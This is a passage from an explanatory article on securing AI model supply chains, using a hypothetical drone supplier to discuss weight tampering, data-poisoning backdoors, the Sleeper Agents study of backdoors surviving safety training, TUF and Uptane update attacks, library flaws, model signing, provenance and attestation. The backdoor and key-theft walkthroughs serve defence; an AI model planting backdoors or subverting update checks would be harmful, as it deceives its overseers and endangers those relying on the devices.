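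The weights file has only 208 bytes, and the team changed 16 of them, or one thirteenth. A large model would probably need a bigger or more carefully chosen edit. The team also loaded the models itself and did not observe any Apple service acting on an altered prediction.

The main obstacle for a real attacker is access. Apple keeps these models on a sealed, read-only part of the system, and the device checks the seal when it starts. The team could make this part writable because they used a virtual iPhone that they had jailbroken, or stripped of Apple's restrictions. On an ordinary iPhone, even an attacker with full administrator rights could not have made the edit. In the team's test, a restart restored the seal and the original predictions, but Agyemang and colleagues argue that an attacker who also controlled the start-up process could make the change permanent.

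The team never reported the edit to Apple, reasoning that an attacker would first need control of the device, so Apple has not given a view on it. They filed three other reports, one about a crash when a program loads Apple's hand-gesture model and two about leaks of internal names. Apple reproduced the crash but declined all three reports because none of the problems crossed a security boundary, and the team agreed.

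For a phone, this seems a reasonable limit for the defence, since someone with that much control could read the owner's messages instead of rearranging suggestions. A small edit could do more harm to the drones' supplier, and a drone may not have a sealed system. If the drone verifies the package only at installation, a technician with access to its storage can change the weights afterwards. Checking the weights each time the drone loads them would detect the change.

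The check has to cover more than the weights. Agyemang and colleagues found that Apple's filter for US English text messages keeps its threshold in a separate file, and treats a message as promotional only if the model's score reaches 0.85. Anyone who could raise the equivalent number in a drone could make it ignore faint cables without changing the model. Three of Apple's models are also built so that the device can retrain them on the user's data. A supplier's signature cannot cover weights the device learns after the supplier signs the model, so the device would need some other way to distinguish its own training from tampering.

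### Would testing find a backdoor?

Malware scanners can't find a backdoor in the weights, so the supplier has to look for it in the model's behaviour. If none of the test pictures shows a cable with a yellow tag, the altered detector can score as well as a clean one, however many pictures the supplier uses.

Guessing the trigger is rarely practical. For a language model, an attacker might choose three words from a list of 10,000, which allows a trillion combinations. A tester who tried 1,000 per second would need about 32 years to try them all. Even a close guess may reveal nothing. When Souly and colleagues gave their fine-tuned models phrases that resembled the trigger, the models nearly always behaved normally.

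Safety training can fail to remove an undetected backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived several kinds of safety training, and larger models were more likely to keep it. In one method, the team searched for prompts that provoked bad behaviour and trained the model not to misbehave in response. This could teach the model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find. The team planted the backdoors in models that had already finished their first round of training, so the result does not show how long a backdoor from poisoned web pages would last.

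More training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They then continued training for at least 1,700 steps without poisoned examples, and the trigger gradually worked less often. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the training data, but they had too few cases to explain the pattern. They could measure the decline because they knew the trigger. The drones' supplier could retrain its detector on trusted pictures, but without knowing the trigger, it would not know whether the backdoor had gone.

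Anthropic argues that defenders still have an advantage, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned examples first and the defender can then study both the data and the finished model. This holds for a supplier that keeps its training data and knows where each part came from. Such a supplier could search for groups of pictures that share an odd detail and an unexpected label, and might well find the yellow tags. The advantage mostly disappears for a supplier that starts from somebody else's model, as many do, or learns from its customers' devices without seeing the pictures.

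If the supplier misses the tags, nothing later in the update channel is likely to stop version 43, which makes the drones ignore every cable with a yellow tag. The later checks work correctly, but the poisoned detector passes them because it does well on the testers' usual pictures, its hash matches the one they recorded, and its signature is valid.

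## How do secure update frameworks work?

A secure update framework is a set of rules for signing releases and checking them on the receiving device. The Update Framework (TUF) is an open design for any kind of software, and Uptane adapts it to vehicles. Both are designed to limit the damage an attacker can do by controlling the network or a download server, or by stealing a signing key. They divide the authority to approve updates among several keys and put an expiry date on every approval.

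Work on The Update Framework (TUF) began in late 2009. It built on the updater of the Tor anonymity network and on the package-manager research of Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had used rented mirrors to show how much an attacker could do with old signed files. TUF defines the signed files and the checks but leaves installation to the supplier's own program. It doesn't depend on what the delivered files contain, so it can deliver a detector's weights as easily as a text editor.

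### Four roles and their keys

In TUF, a role is the right to sign one kind of metadata file. Each role has one or more keys and a threshold, the number of different keys that must sign the file before a device accepts it. The table shows the four required roles, with invented values for the drone fleet.

| Role | What its file contains | Keys needed | File valid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys and threshold of every role, including root itself | 3 of 5, offline | 1 year |
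| Targets | The name, size and hash of each file a drone may install | 2 of 3, offline | 90 days |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | 1, online | 30 days |
| Timestamp | The version number, size and hash of the current snapshot file | 1, online | 7 days |

An offline key is stored on a machine or hardware token with no network connection, so somebody has to be present to use it. An online key is stored on a server that signs automatically.

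The targets file lists the approved software. For version 42, two of the three engineers who hold targets keys sign a short file containing the hash of the new weights. If the supplier has one targets file for the detector and another for maps, the snapshot file records which versions of the two belong together. The supplier's server signs a new timestamp every day, even when nothing has changed, so that a drone can tell current information from an old copy.

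The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* explains why the timestamp and the snapshot are separate files. Devices fetch the timestamp very often, so it should be small, and its key has to be online, where it is easiest to steal. Giving the snapshot its own key lets a supplier keep that key offline. The drones' supplier keeps it online instead, so that it can renew the snapshot without calling anyone in. This departs from the specification, which recommends keeping every key offline except those for timestamps and for an optional list of mirrors.

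Thresholds protect against loss as well as theft. If signing requires three of five root keys, the supplier can still sign after losing two in a fire, but a thief who steals two cannot sign. This works only if different people keep the keys in different places, because three keys in one safe are no harder to steal than one.

The holders of the targets keys can also delegate, which means trusting other keys to sign some of the files. The supplier could let its map team sign anything in the maps folder with any two of the team's four keys. A thief who stole two of those keys could send the drones a false map, which might be dangerous, but could not send them a new detector. To end the delegation, the supplier signs a new targets file that omits it.

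If two delegations cover the same file, the drone follows the one listed first. If that team hasn't signed the file, the drone normally goes on to the second. The supplier can prevent this by marking the first delegation as terminating, so that the second team can't supply its own version of the file.

### What a drone checks, in order

Each drone leaves the factory with a trusted copy of the root file. TUF cannot protect a drone whose first root file is false. Whenever the drone looks for an update, it goes through these steps:

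1. It notes the time and uses it for every expiry check that follows. A genuine file therefore can't expire halfway through a long round of downloads.
2. It updates its root file, one version at a time. If it has version 4, it accepts version 5 only if three of the keys in version 4 and three of those in version 5 have signed it. This stops an attacker from introducing keys of their own and installing arbitrary software. The number must be exactly one higher, which stops a rollback to a root file with old and perhaps stolen keys. When the drone finds no newer version, it checks that the last one has not expired, in case someone is freezing it.
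3. It downloads the timestamp and checks the signature, which stops a forgery. It rejects a lower version number than it has already seen, either for the timestamp or for the snapshot named in it, which stops a rollback. It rejects an expired timestamp, which limits a freeze.
4. It downloads the snapshot and compares its hash and version number with the timestamp, which stops a mix-and-match attack. It checks the signature and the expiry date as before. It also rejects the snapshot if any targets file in it has gone back to a lower number or disappeared, since either would be a rollback.
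5. It downloads the targets file and compares it with the snapshot, again to stop a mix-and-match attack. It checks that two of the three targets keys have signed the file and that it has not expired. If the detector isn't listed there, the drone follows the delegations.
6. It downloads the weights, stopping at the size given in the targets file, which prevents an endless data attack. It then computes the hash, which exposes a replaced or wrong file. Only after this does the drone's own program receive the weights.

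The drone also limits each metadata file to perhaps tens of kilobytes. If a check fails, the drone reports the failure, keeps what it has and tries again later.

A check alone can't fix a fast-forward attack, because the drone may already have stored an absurdly high version number. When a new root file replaces the timestamp or snapshot key, the drone deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot files. The supplier can therefore repair the fleet remotely by replacing the keys.

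The rollback checks compare the version numbers of metadata files, not those of the detector. If version 42 of the detector were worse than version 41, the supplier could sign a new targets file, with a higher number, that lists version 41 again. The drones would accept it under their usual rules, so the supplier wouldn't need to make an exception that an attacker could exploit. But the supplier must make sure that its own installation program doesn't reject a detector just because its version number is lower than that of the installed one.

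Large models take a long time to download, so they need two further precautions. The supplier may publish version 43 while a drone is still downloading version 42. TUF handles this with consistent snapshots, which put a version number or hash in every file's name so that new files don't overwrite old ones. An attacker may also send the file so slowly that the update never finishes. TUF does not list this attack, known as slow retrieval, among those it stops, and expiry dates don't help because the drone checks them against the time the update started. The supplier has to set a minimum download speed or a time limit itself.

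### How long can an attacker hide version 42?

Suppose the supplier signs timestamp 300 on a Monday at 06:00. One minute later it releases version 42 with timestamp 301. An attacker who controls the Wi-Fi at a customer's site keeps a copy of timestamp 300 and sends it to the drones in place of every later one.

Timestamp 300 has a valid signature and expires at 06:00 on the following Monday, so the attacker can replay it to hide version 42 for 6 days, 23 hours and 59 minutes. Earlier timestamps expire sooner and later ones lead to version 42, so the attacker can never hide it for longer than one timestamp is valid, or 7 days from the release. A drone that has already received timestamp 301 will reject timestamp 300 as a rollback.

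The drone should then detect a problem, but a client that follows the specification's steps literally may not. Such a client compares a new timestamp's number with the stored one before it checks the expiry date. If the numbers match, it ends the round without an error, because a match normally means that nothing has changed. A drone that accepted timestamp 300 on Tuesday and received it again a week later would therefore stop before checking the date, and might not raise an alarm until its root file expired, up to a year later.

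This is almost certainly unintended, since under The Update Framework devices must not trust an expired file, and the framework is meant to ensure that they detect an indefinite freeze. The supplier can fix this by making each drone check the expiry dates of all its stored metadata at every update check and before every flight.

With that addition, the drone can detect after 7 days that it may be missing an update. It is still running version 41 and can still hit the cable. The attacker can keep blocking its connection, and TUF leaves the response to the supplier. The supplier could program the drone to avoid power lines until it receives a fresh timestamp, or send a technician with the update on a memory stick. If the drone only logs the error, the expiry date doesn't make the flight any safer.

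A shorter validity period would shorten the freeze but cause more false alarms. With a 7-day period, the signing server can miss six daily signatures in a row before any drone's timestamp expires. With a one-day period, a single missed signature could ground the fleet. A drone that spends two weeks at a site without a connection would have an expired timestamp either way, so operators need a way to connect it before it flies.

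### What can an attacker do with stolen keys?

The next table assumes that the attacker controls the drone's connection and has stolen the keys in the first column. It also assumes that the drone's clock is right and that the drone makes every check, including the added one on stored files. The supplier lists hashes in both its timestamp and its snapshot.

| Keys stolen | What the attacker can do | Limit |
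|---|---|---|
| None | Hide version 42 | 7 days after release |
| Timestamp | Hide version 42; raise the timestamp's version number so that drones refuse genuine ones | 30 days for the hiding; the refusals last until the keys change |
| Timestamp and snapshot | The same, and combine separately signed files in ways the supplier never released | 90 days for the hiding; the refusals last until the keys change |
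| One targets key | Nothing more than with no keys | One signature short of the threshold |
| Two targets keys | Nothing more than with no keys, unless the snapshot omits hashes | The hash in the genuine snapshot |
| Two targets keys, timestamp and snapshot | Install any software | Until a new root file reaches the drone |
| Two root keys | Nothing more than with no keys | One signature short of the threshold |
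| Three root keys | Replace all other keys and install any software | Until somebody repairs the drone by another route |

The three limits on hiding version 42 follow from which key signs each expiry date. A thief with the timestamp key can sign a timestamp that doesn't expire until 2099, but it must still point to a genuine snapshot that lists the old targets file, and any such snapshot expires at most 30 days after version 42 comes out. A thief who also has the snapshot key can renew the snapshot, but not the old targets file, which is valid for at most 90 days. The snapshot key alone doesn't help the thief, because the drone checks the snapshot against the hash in the timestamp.

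Because the supplier keeps the snapshot key on the same server as the timestamp key, an attacker who breaks into that server can freeze updates for up to 90 days instead of 30. The supplier could keep the convenience of a single server and shorten the maximum freeze by making targets files expire sooner, but two engineers would then have to renew them more often.

A thief with either online key can't return a drone from version 42 to version 41, because the drone stores the version number of the targets file that listed 42 and rejects any targets file with a lower number. A drone fresh from the factory has no stored number, so the thief could give it version 41 until the old targets file expires.

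A thief with both online keys can mix old and new files only if separate targets files describe them. If different teams sign a camera program and its weights, for example, the thief could combine a new program with old weights, as long as neither targets file has a lower version number than the drone has already seen. The supplier can prevent this by listing the program and its weights in one targets file and having the installer refuse to load one without the other.

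What a thief can do with two targets keys depends on whether the snapshot includes the hashes of targets files, a detail that a supplier could easily get wrong. The Update Framework allows the snapshot to omit these hashes to keep it small. The drone then recognises a targets file only by its version number and signatures, so the thief could sign a malicious targets file with the same version number as the genuine one and substitute it on the way to the drone. The file would pass every check, and so would any detector it listed. If the snapshot includes the hashes, the thief also needs both online keys, or a way to get the supplier's server to publish the malicious file. A server that automatically signs a snapshot for any properly signed targets file would publish it.

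When the supplier discovers a theft, at least three holders of root keys sign a new root file that replaces the stolen keys. Drones that receive the file stop trusting the stolen keys at once. But a thief who controls a drone's connection can withhold the file, and the drone will keep trusting the stolen keys until its old root file expires, which in this fleet could take a year. Renewing the root every three months would reduce the maximum delay to about three months, but the key holders would have to bring out their offline keys four times a year.

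A drone that has been in a warehouse for years can still catch up. It fetches every root file it has missed and, since the holders of the previous keys signed each new one, follows the chain of signatures to the current keys. This works even if the files in between have expired, but the supplier has to keep all its old root files online.

If attackers steal three root keys, the supplier cannot use the framework to fix the problem remotely. The Update Framework calls safe recovery "nearly impossible" and advises the supplier to assume that attackers have taken over the affected machines.

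### Uptane and the two repositories

A car contains many small computers, called electronic control units (ECUs), which often come from different suppliers and vary widely in memory and connection speed. The manufacturer also needs to send different software to different cars. A drone can be similar on a smaller scale, with separate computers for the radio, the flight controls and the detector. The Uptane standard is written for ground vehicles but mentions autonomous aircraft and medical devices as other possible uses.

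People with offline keys can approve a few releases a month, but they cannot sign individual instructions for every car. A server can sign those instructions, but only with online keys. To support both kinds of signing, Uptane uses two repositories, each with its own root, targets, snapshot and timestamp roles.

The Image repository holds the software and the signed descriptions of it. People control the repository and don't change it often. They can delegate signing to suppliers, so the company that makes a brake unit, for example, signs the brake software.

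The mostly automated Director repository selects what each vehicle should install. The vehicle's main computer, called the Primary, sends the Director a signed list of the software on every ECU. The Director compares the list with its own inventory, works out which new images are compatible, and signs instructions for that vehicle, specifying which ECU should install each image.

The Primary carries out full verification. It checks the metadata from both repositories, in much the same order as a TUF client, and accepts an image only if both list the same size and hash for it. It then passes the image and the metadata to the other ECUs, called Secondaries. They should also carry out full verification, but the standard lets those that can't do so verify partially, by checking only the Director's targets file and then comparing the image with it. Uptane's *Best Practices* lists three big decisions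 for each ECU: whether it uses full or partial verification, what type of key it has, and whether its updates are encrypted.

Suppose a thief breaks into the drone fleet's Director and steals all its keys. The radio unit, acting as the Primary, would reject a forged detector because the Image repository has no matching entry. The thief could still order the drones to install genuine images, including old ones. To stop this, Uptane recommends that each image's description include a release counter, which must never go down, and a list of the hardware it fits. Both repositories have to agree on these values, so the thief can't change them. But because these fields are only recommended, a supplier may leave out the counter, and someone with the Director's keys could then order a rollback to any image that the Image repository still lists.

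A flight controller that verifies only partially is more vulnerable because it never checks the Image repository. A thief with the Director's targets key can therefore sign instructions for it to install any program. The Primary would normally refuse to pass that program on, but a thief who also controlled the Primary or the wiring between the two computers could deliver it and take over the flight controls. The standard assumes that an attacker could gain either kind of access, and the Primary is often the computer most exposed to outside networks.

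Replacing a stolen key may not protect a partially verifying ECU. The ECU would learn of the change from the Director's root file, but it isn't required to read that file. If it doesn't, it may go on trusting the stolen key. A supplier that has to use partial verification should at least add a check of the root file, and should use partial verification only on computers that can do little harm.

Uptane also helps the supplier detect attacks. Each ECU signs a report of the software it is running, the latest time it can verify, and any attack it has detected. The report includes a number that changes every time, so an attacker can't replay an old one. Every ECU must monitor its download speed and should alert the Director if it falls below a set threshold, which makes a slow retrieval attack much easier to notice than under TUF. The supplier could spot a drone that keeps reporting version 41,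 and could treat one that stops reporting as another possible victim.

Some ECUs have no room for two copies of their software, so they have to overwrite the old program while downloading the new one and can compute the new program's hash only afterwards. If the hash is wrong or an attacker interrupts the download, the ECU may have nothing left to run, even if it checks signatures perfectly. Uptane recommends first saving a copy of the old program elsewhere, for instance on the Primary, so that it can be restored.

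### Why the clock matters

An expiry date protects a drone only if the drone's clock is correct. If an attacker can set the clock back every week, timestamp 300 never expires and the freeze can last indefinitely. If they set the clock far ahead, every genuine file looks expired and the drone rejects all updates. A clock that resets to a past date when the battery is removed can make expired files look valid even without an attacker.

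Uptane requires every ECU to have a secure source of time but lets the manufacturer choose the source. The factory must also give each ECU the current time, or signed evidence of a recent time. The Primary should then pass the time on to the Secondaries. However, at installation, an ECU that can't verify a signed time message may skip that step. The Update Framework lists wrong clocks among its open questions.

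The supplier can limit the damage by having the drone store the latest time it has verified and reject any earlier one. An attacker then can't set the clock back past that time, though this doesn't give the drone the correct time.

### A faithful delivery of the wrong file

Both frameworks deliver whatever the supplier has signed, including the poisoned detector that ignores cables with yellow tags. Uptane excludes malware inside a trusted package and break-ins to build systems from its scope, and recommends combining the framework with tools that protect the steps before delivery.

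Offline targets keys can still help against an intruder in the build pipeline if engineers check the package before they sign it. In the second attack on LiteLLM, in October 2026 after the March compromise, the attacker used stolen tokens to start and approve a release. With TUF and two offline keys, the attacker would also have needed two people to sign. Those people would have stopped the release only if they had checked the package against an independent record, such as a tester's hash. If they sign whatever the pipeline produces, the two keys do little more than delay the release.

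TUF's protection also ends once it hands over the file, so the drone still needs to check the weights each time it loads them.

### Errors in the programs that do the checking

A supplier that adopts TUF usually uses an existing library instead of writing the checks itself. Several of these libraries have omitted or weakened the checks that make TUF worth using.

The best example is go-tuf, a version of TUF written in Go. Before release 0.3.0, it did not compare new timestamp, snapshot and targets files with the ones it had already trusted, according to NVD's *CVE-2022-29173 Detail*, a May 2022 entry in the US government's vulnerability database. It compared their version numbers with zero, and since every real version number is higher than that, the rollback check always passed. A drone using this library would have verified all the signatures correctly and still accepted the old metadata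 for version 41. Sound metadata on the server could not prevent this, because the fault was in the client.

Later flaws affected signature thresholds. GitHub's *go-tuf improperly validates the configured threshold for delegations* (2026) reports that go-tuf's second major version accepted a threshold of zero, which means a file needs no signatures, until release 2.3.1. An attacker could not simply choose this setting, since it has to come from a compromised or misconfigured repository, but a supplier's typing error could have switched off signature checks without warning.

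AWS maintains tough, a TUF library written in Rust. Before version 0.22.0, it could count signatures from the same key more than once when checking a delegated role. GitHub's *awslabs/tough Delegated Roles have a Signature Threshold Bypass* (2026) explains that someone with one valid key could meet the threshold alone. If the drones' supplier had delegated the detector to a team with a threshold of two, a thief would have needed only one of the team's keys. AWS's *Issues in tough library and tuftool CLI utility* (2026) lists every version from 0.1.0 until 0.22.0 as affected by at least one of the three flaws AWS fixed at the time. The TUF specification explicitly requires clients to count each key only once, so the double counting was another failure to implement an existing rule.

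The same library had four other flaws a year earlier. AWS's *Issue with tough, versions prior to 0.20.0 (Multiple CVEs)* (2025) describes one that caused tough to miss some rollbacks when a supplier used delegation. In another, tough correctly rejected an old timestamp but stored it anyway, so a failed rollback attack could still have made it refuse valid updates.

None of these notices reports that attackers used the flaws. The notices are still a serious warning, because ordinary use would not reveal such flaws, since updates arrive normally whether or not a client would reject a bad one. Expert review may help, but the problems can be varied. X41 D-Sec's *Code Review of the Go TUF Implementation* (2023) rated one finding, about links between files on the repository side, as medium and another, about the reuse of keys, as low.

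Testing with deliberately bad metadata is a more direct way to find missing checks. A shared test project, TUF-Conformance, found the flaws in tough that AWS fixed in 2025, according to GitHub's *GHSA-76g3-38jv-wxh4* (2025). The drones' supplier should run such tests on the software it installs. It could send a test drone an old timestamp, an expired one, one the drone had received before that has since expired, and a targets file with two signatures from one key. The drone should reject or report each one.

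### Is anyone using TUF for AI?

The clearest connection between The Update Framework (TUF) and AI models is Sigstore, a public service for signing software that model publishers can also use. Sigstore distributes the keys for checking its signatures through a TUF repository. A test script in GitHub's *Update Timestamp (#1232)* shows that the project runs TUF client programs against this repository when someone changes it. A user who verifies a model with Sigstore may therefore rely on TUF without knowing it. However, TUF protects only the keys. The model itself can come from any download server, without the protection against freezes and rollbacks that a TUF repository would give it.

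Public examples of an AI supplier sending model weights to devices through TUF or Uptane are hard to find. That may partly be because suppliers seldom describe their update systems, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that no supplier does this. TUF can handle a model in any format, since it needs only the file's name, size and hash. The harder part is the surrounding work, such as keeping offline keys in several places, renewing metadata files before they expire, and deciding what a drone should do if they expire anyway.

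## How can anyone check where a model came from and which version is running?

The drones' supplier decides what its own drones verify, but it depends on models from other companies. Suppose it builds each new detector on a general vision model from a hub, and pays a provider to run a language model that turns the drones' findings into inspection reports. The vision model comes as files, so the supplier can check whether they are the publisher's and ask how the publisher made them. For the language model, the supplier can only rely on what the provider says about which model is running.

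### Are these the publisher's bytes?

A model on a hub is usually a folder that holds the weights, often split into several files, together with settings and other data the model needs. Signing each file separately would leave the folder open to a mix-and-match attack. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, puts one signature on the whole folder. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends the format and explains how it works:

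1. The publisher's program computes a hash of every file in the folder.
2. It writes a manifest, which lists each file with its hash.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the signature in a separate file, so the method works with any model format.
4. The user's program checks that the signature is valid and that it comes from a publisher the user trusts.
5. The program hashes the files on the user's disk and compares them with the manifest. The model passes only if every hash matches.

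Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this check on a small IBM language model. The model passed, then failed after Red Hat deleted one settings file.

Hashing the files separately saves time, because a computer can hash several at once. A user can also skip hashing files they don't need, such as a pickle copy of weights that they will load from safetensors. Their program must then be unable to load the pickle copy, since nobody has checked it.

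CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and again at publication, because an insider could alter it in between. Users should verify it when they download it and, ideally, again just before they load it.

The publisher can sign with a long-lived key or use Sigstore, a public signing service that removes the need to keep one. With Sigstore, the publisher logs in with an existing account, such as a GitHub account, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a short-lived certificate that links the account to a new key. The publisher's program signs the manifest with that key, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log called Rekor.

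To verify the model, the user states which account should have signed it and which company vouches for that account. A program that skips this check and accepts every valid Sigstore signature would accept an attacker's, because anyone can get a Sigstore certificate in their own name. Attackers also have reason to steal the account instead of a signing key.

NVIDIA has used OMS since March 2025 to sign all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says this made NGC the first major model hub to sign its models. A badge on a model's web page shows that the model has a signature, but users still have to verify it. NVIDIA's instructions have them download the certificate they need for this from the same NGC service that provides the models. An intruder in that service might be able to replace both the certificate and the models, so a careful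 user would save the certificate once and compare later copies with it.

The page's example of a signed model is Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. NVIDIA's signature shows the files are the ones NVIDIA published. A user would need a signature or hash from Meta to check whether they are also the ones Meta released.

### Verifying a model as it loads

Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, mention an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's models, and argue that users should ideally verify a model before each use. This would be quick for a small detector on a drone but can be slow for a large model on a server. Gan and Ghodsi report that an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion weights. At that speed, hashing the 131 GB version of Llama in NVIDIA's catalogue would take more than six minutes.

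Models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which do thousands of calculations at once. Standard hashing doesn't suit them, because each step needs the result of the one before. Sentry instead uses a Merkle tree, cutting the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashing all the blocks at the same time, and then hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains. It does this after the weights reach the GPU's memory, so it also detects changes made on the disk or on the way from it. Some servers load models straight from storage into the GPU, and a check on the main processor would slow them down because the data would have to go there first.

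The fastest version of Sentry was between 11 and 269 times as fast as the ordinary processor, with the highest figure for the largest model and the SHA3 hash function. With SHA-256, for which ordinary processors have special instructions, the speedup on the main test GPU was at most 30 times. The fastest version needed 54 MB of extra memory for an 8.6 GB model, while a simpler version first copied the whole model and needed twice the space. Signing took about 9 milliseconds.

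Sentry also verifies training data as it arrives. When Gan and Ghodsi loaded pictures in small batches, verification took 13% of the loading time, compared with 41% on the ordinary processor.

The largest model tested with Sentry was GPT2-XL, which is small by current standards, and Sentry runs only on NVIDIA's GPUs. It also depends on the security of the computer that runs the check, because an intruder who controls that computer could switch the check off. When Sentry signs a model, it copies the private key into the memory of the GPU that has been running the training program. A publisher that wants to isolate its signing key would have to sign elsewhere and use Sentry only for verification.

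### How many people sign and verify?

NVIDIA signs all its own models in one catalogue, but Google's researchers found in 2024 that few people signed theirs on Hugging Face. Public figures are hard to find for the share of all models that are signed and for the share of users who verify signatures. The share of users who verify matters more, because an unchecked signature doesn't protect them. Notepad++, for example, signed its installers, but its updater ignored the signatures. A hub could estimate how many users verify by publishing how often people download a model's signature file along with the model, though the estimate would be too high because some people would download the signature and never check it.

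*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the descriptions of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face. Only 7.1% named any training dataset, and 29.6% named the model they were based on. A model trained from scratch has no base model to name, so leaving one out is not always an omission. Even when a description includes these details, it does not by itself prove how the model was made.

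### How was it made?

CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of claims that a publisher can sign about a model. For version 42, the drones' supplier could sign an integrity claim that the detector has a certain hash. It could also sign a provenance claim that a particular training job made the detector from a particular set of pictures and base model, and a property claim, such as that the detector found 98% of the cables in a test set. Others can sign claims about the model too, so an outside laboratory could sign its own confirmation of the 98% result.

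A signature shows who made a claim but doesn't prove that the claim is true. CoSAI leaves users to decide which signers to believe, and to trust a signer less after a false claim. This protects later users better than the first people deceived by the claim.

Provenance claims are useful when a program can check them. In-toto, a framework for recording the steps in making software, has each party sign a record of what it did, including the hashes of what it received and what it produced. If the training record for version 42 gives one hash for the finished checkpoint, and the quantization record gives a different hash for the checkpoint that quantization started from, somebody swapped the file between the two steps. A program can detect this by comparing the two hashes, without any logic specific to detectors.

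SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets rules for how software is built and grades how hard it would be to forge the record of a build. At the lowest level, the record only has to exist. At higher levels, the build service has to sign it, so that a script inside the build can't fill it with false information. The strictest rules also forbid one build from planting files in a cache that another build uses, the method attackers used to get into TanStack's release.

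OMS stores its manifest as an in-toto statement, so a publisher can add other claims to the same signed document. But in September 2025, CoSAI described signed provenance as a goal for future releases of the OMS software. So users could often verify who published a signed model without learning anything about how the publisher made it.

### Can someone else repeat the work?

The strongest check on a claim about where a file came from is to repeat the step that supposedly produced it and see whether the result is identical. More than 96% of the packages for one version of Debian passed this test. For AI models, quantization takes far less computation to repeat than training. People who run a model on their own computer typically download a small quantized version from a third party, and the publisher's signature on the original weights does not cover that file.

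Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face collections of models in GGUF, a popular format for quantized models. Two contained no model file. The original weights and other data needed to repeat the quantization were available for 148 of the other 198. But none of the 198 recorded the computer and software used in enough detail for an outsider to repeat it with certainty, partly because GGUF has no field for this information.

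A quantizer searches for the best scale for each small group of weights, and rounding can change which scale it picks. Some compilers combine a multiplication and an addition into one operation that rounds once, while others keep them as two operations that each round. This tiny difference can change the file's hash.

Liu and Tsai tried to recreate files from four of the collections. They could not reproduce any file of the most common type from the published information alone. When they also supplied the right compiler setting and, for some models, the exact recipe for each part, they reproduced seven of the eight files they tried, bit for bit. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical files on all the systems they tested and made the model's predictions only 0.06% worse. The problem therefore seems easy to fix if publishers of quantized models adopt such a setting or record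 the one they used.

An approximate match is much weaker evidence than an exact one. Liu and Tsai found that an attacker could hide random changes to about 0.2% of the weights among the normal differences between computers, and that a carefully targeted edit escaped their statistical test. Even an exact match confirms only that the quantization was done faithfully. If somebody built the original weights to misbehave once quantized, an honest quantizer will produce the harmful file, and anyone who repeats the work will get the same file.

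### What does a transparency log add?

If a supplier, or someone who has stolen its signing key, secretly signs a version of the detector for just one customer, that customer's drones can refuse it because it isn't in the public log.

Rekor and similar logs also use a Merkle tree, in which the final hash, called the root, depends on every entry. To prove that version 42 is in the log, the operator supplies the other hashes needed to compute the root from version 42's hash. In a log of a million entries, that takes only about 20 hashes. If the operator deleted or changed an old entry, the root would no longer be consistent with the one users saved earlier.

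A dishonest operator could show the victim one log and everyone else another, so users or independent monitors need to compare the roots they receive.

A log makes a malicious release visible, but it doesn't stop anyone from signing one, and somebody still has to check the log. The drones' supplier could run a program that reads the log and raises an alarm if it finds a signature in the supplier's name that the supplier didn't make. A log also preserves evidence. The attacker who released malware as LiteLLM in October 2026 deleted the records of the workflow runs, but could not have deleted an entry from a public log that somebody else ran.

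### Would provenance have helped with Axios?

Adventures in Nodeland's *Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (2026) argues that signed provenance would have failed in the Axios case. Its author, who maintains JavaScript packages, was a target of the same campaign. The attackers posed as a real company, tricked the Axios maintainer Jason Saayman into installing malware, and took over his logged-in browser sessions, which made their activity on npm and GitHub indistinguishable from his. The article argues that if Axios had published through an approved workflow, the provenance record would have shown the right person and made the malicious release look more trustworthy.

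A provenance record can show which account started a release but not who was using the account, so it doesn't prove that the release is safe.

The objection is weaker for the part of the record that describes the process, which identifies the source code and workflow that built the package. A thief who uploads a package directly from a stolen session cannot give it a record signed by the build service, so users who require one would reject the package. They would have rejected the March upload of LiteLLM, which never went through the project's build. To get a valid record, the thief has to use the project's own workflow, which usually means putting the malicious code where other maintainers may see it. The TanStack attackers avoided this by hiding their code in the build cache, so requiring a record makes an attack harder but not impossible.

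The article goes too far in calling provenance "worse than useless" against an attacker who has taken over a maintainer's identity, since investigators can at least use a valid record to find which workflow and source code to examine. But provenance could be worse than useless for users who see a checkmark on a package's page and check nothing else.

The article proposes, among other measures, that a second maintainer approve each release of a very popular package with a separate signature, and that npm flag releases from unfamiliar devices. The second signature would probably have stopped the Axios release. But the same campaign approached maintainers of several other popular packages, so attackers who needed two signatures might have targeted two maintainers. A device check would have helped less, because the attackers had full access to Saayman's computer and could have published from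 there.

A true record can also describe a harmful model, such as the poisoned version 43.

### What is a remote provider running?

The supplier can't hash a model that stays on someone else's server, but the server's hardware can do it and report the result. This is called attestation, and it works roughly as follows:

1. As the server starts, its hardware computes a hash of the software it loads, called a measurement.
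2. The hardware signs the measurement with a key that its manufacturer built in, and that the server's operator cannot extract.
3. The customer's device checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one it expects.
4. If they match, the device encrypts its request so that only that server can read it.

The customer needs to know which measurement to expect, and can look it up in a transparency log. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop, combines attestation with such a log. Apple records the measurement of every software version its servers run in a public log, and publishes the software images so that researchers can inspect them. Before a phone sends a request, it checks the servers' attestations, and it encrypts the request only for servers whose measurements are in the log. If Apple, or an intruder at Apple, ran a special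 version to spy on one user, that user's phone would not send it data unless the version had first appeared in the public log.

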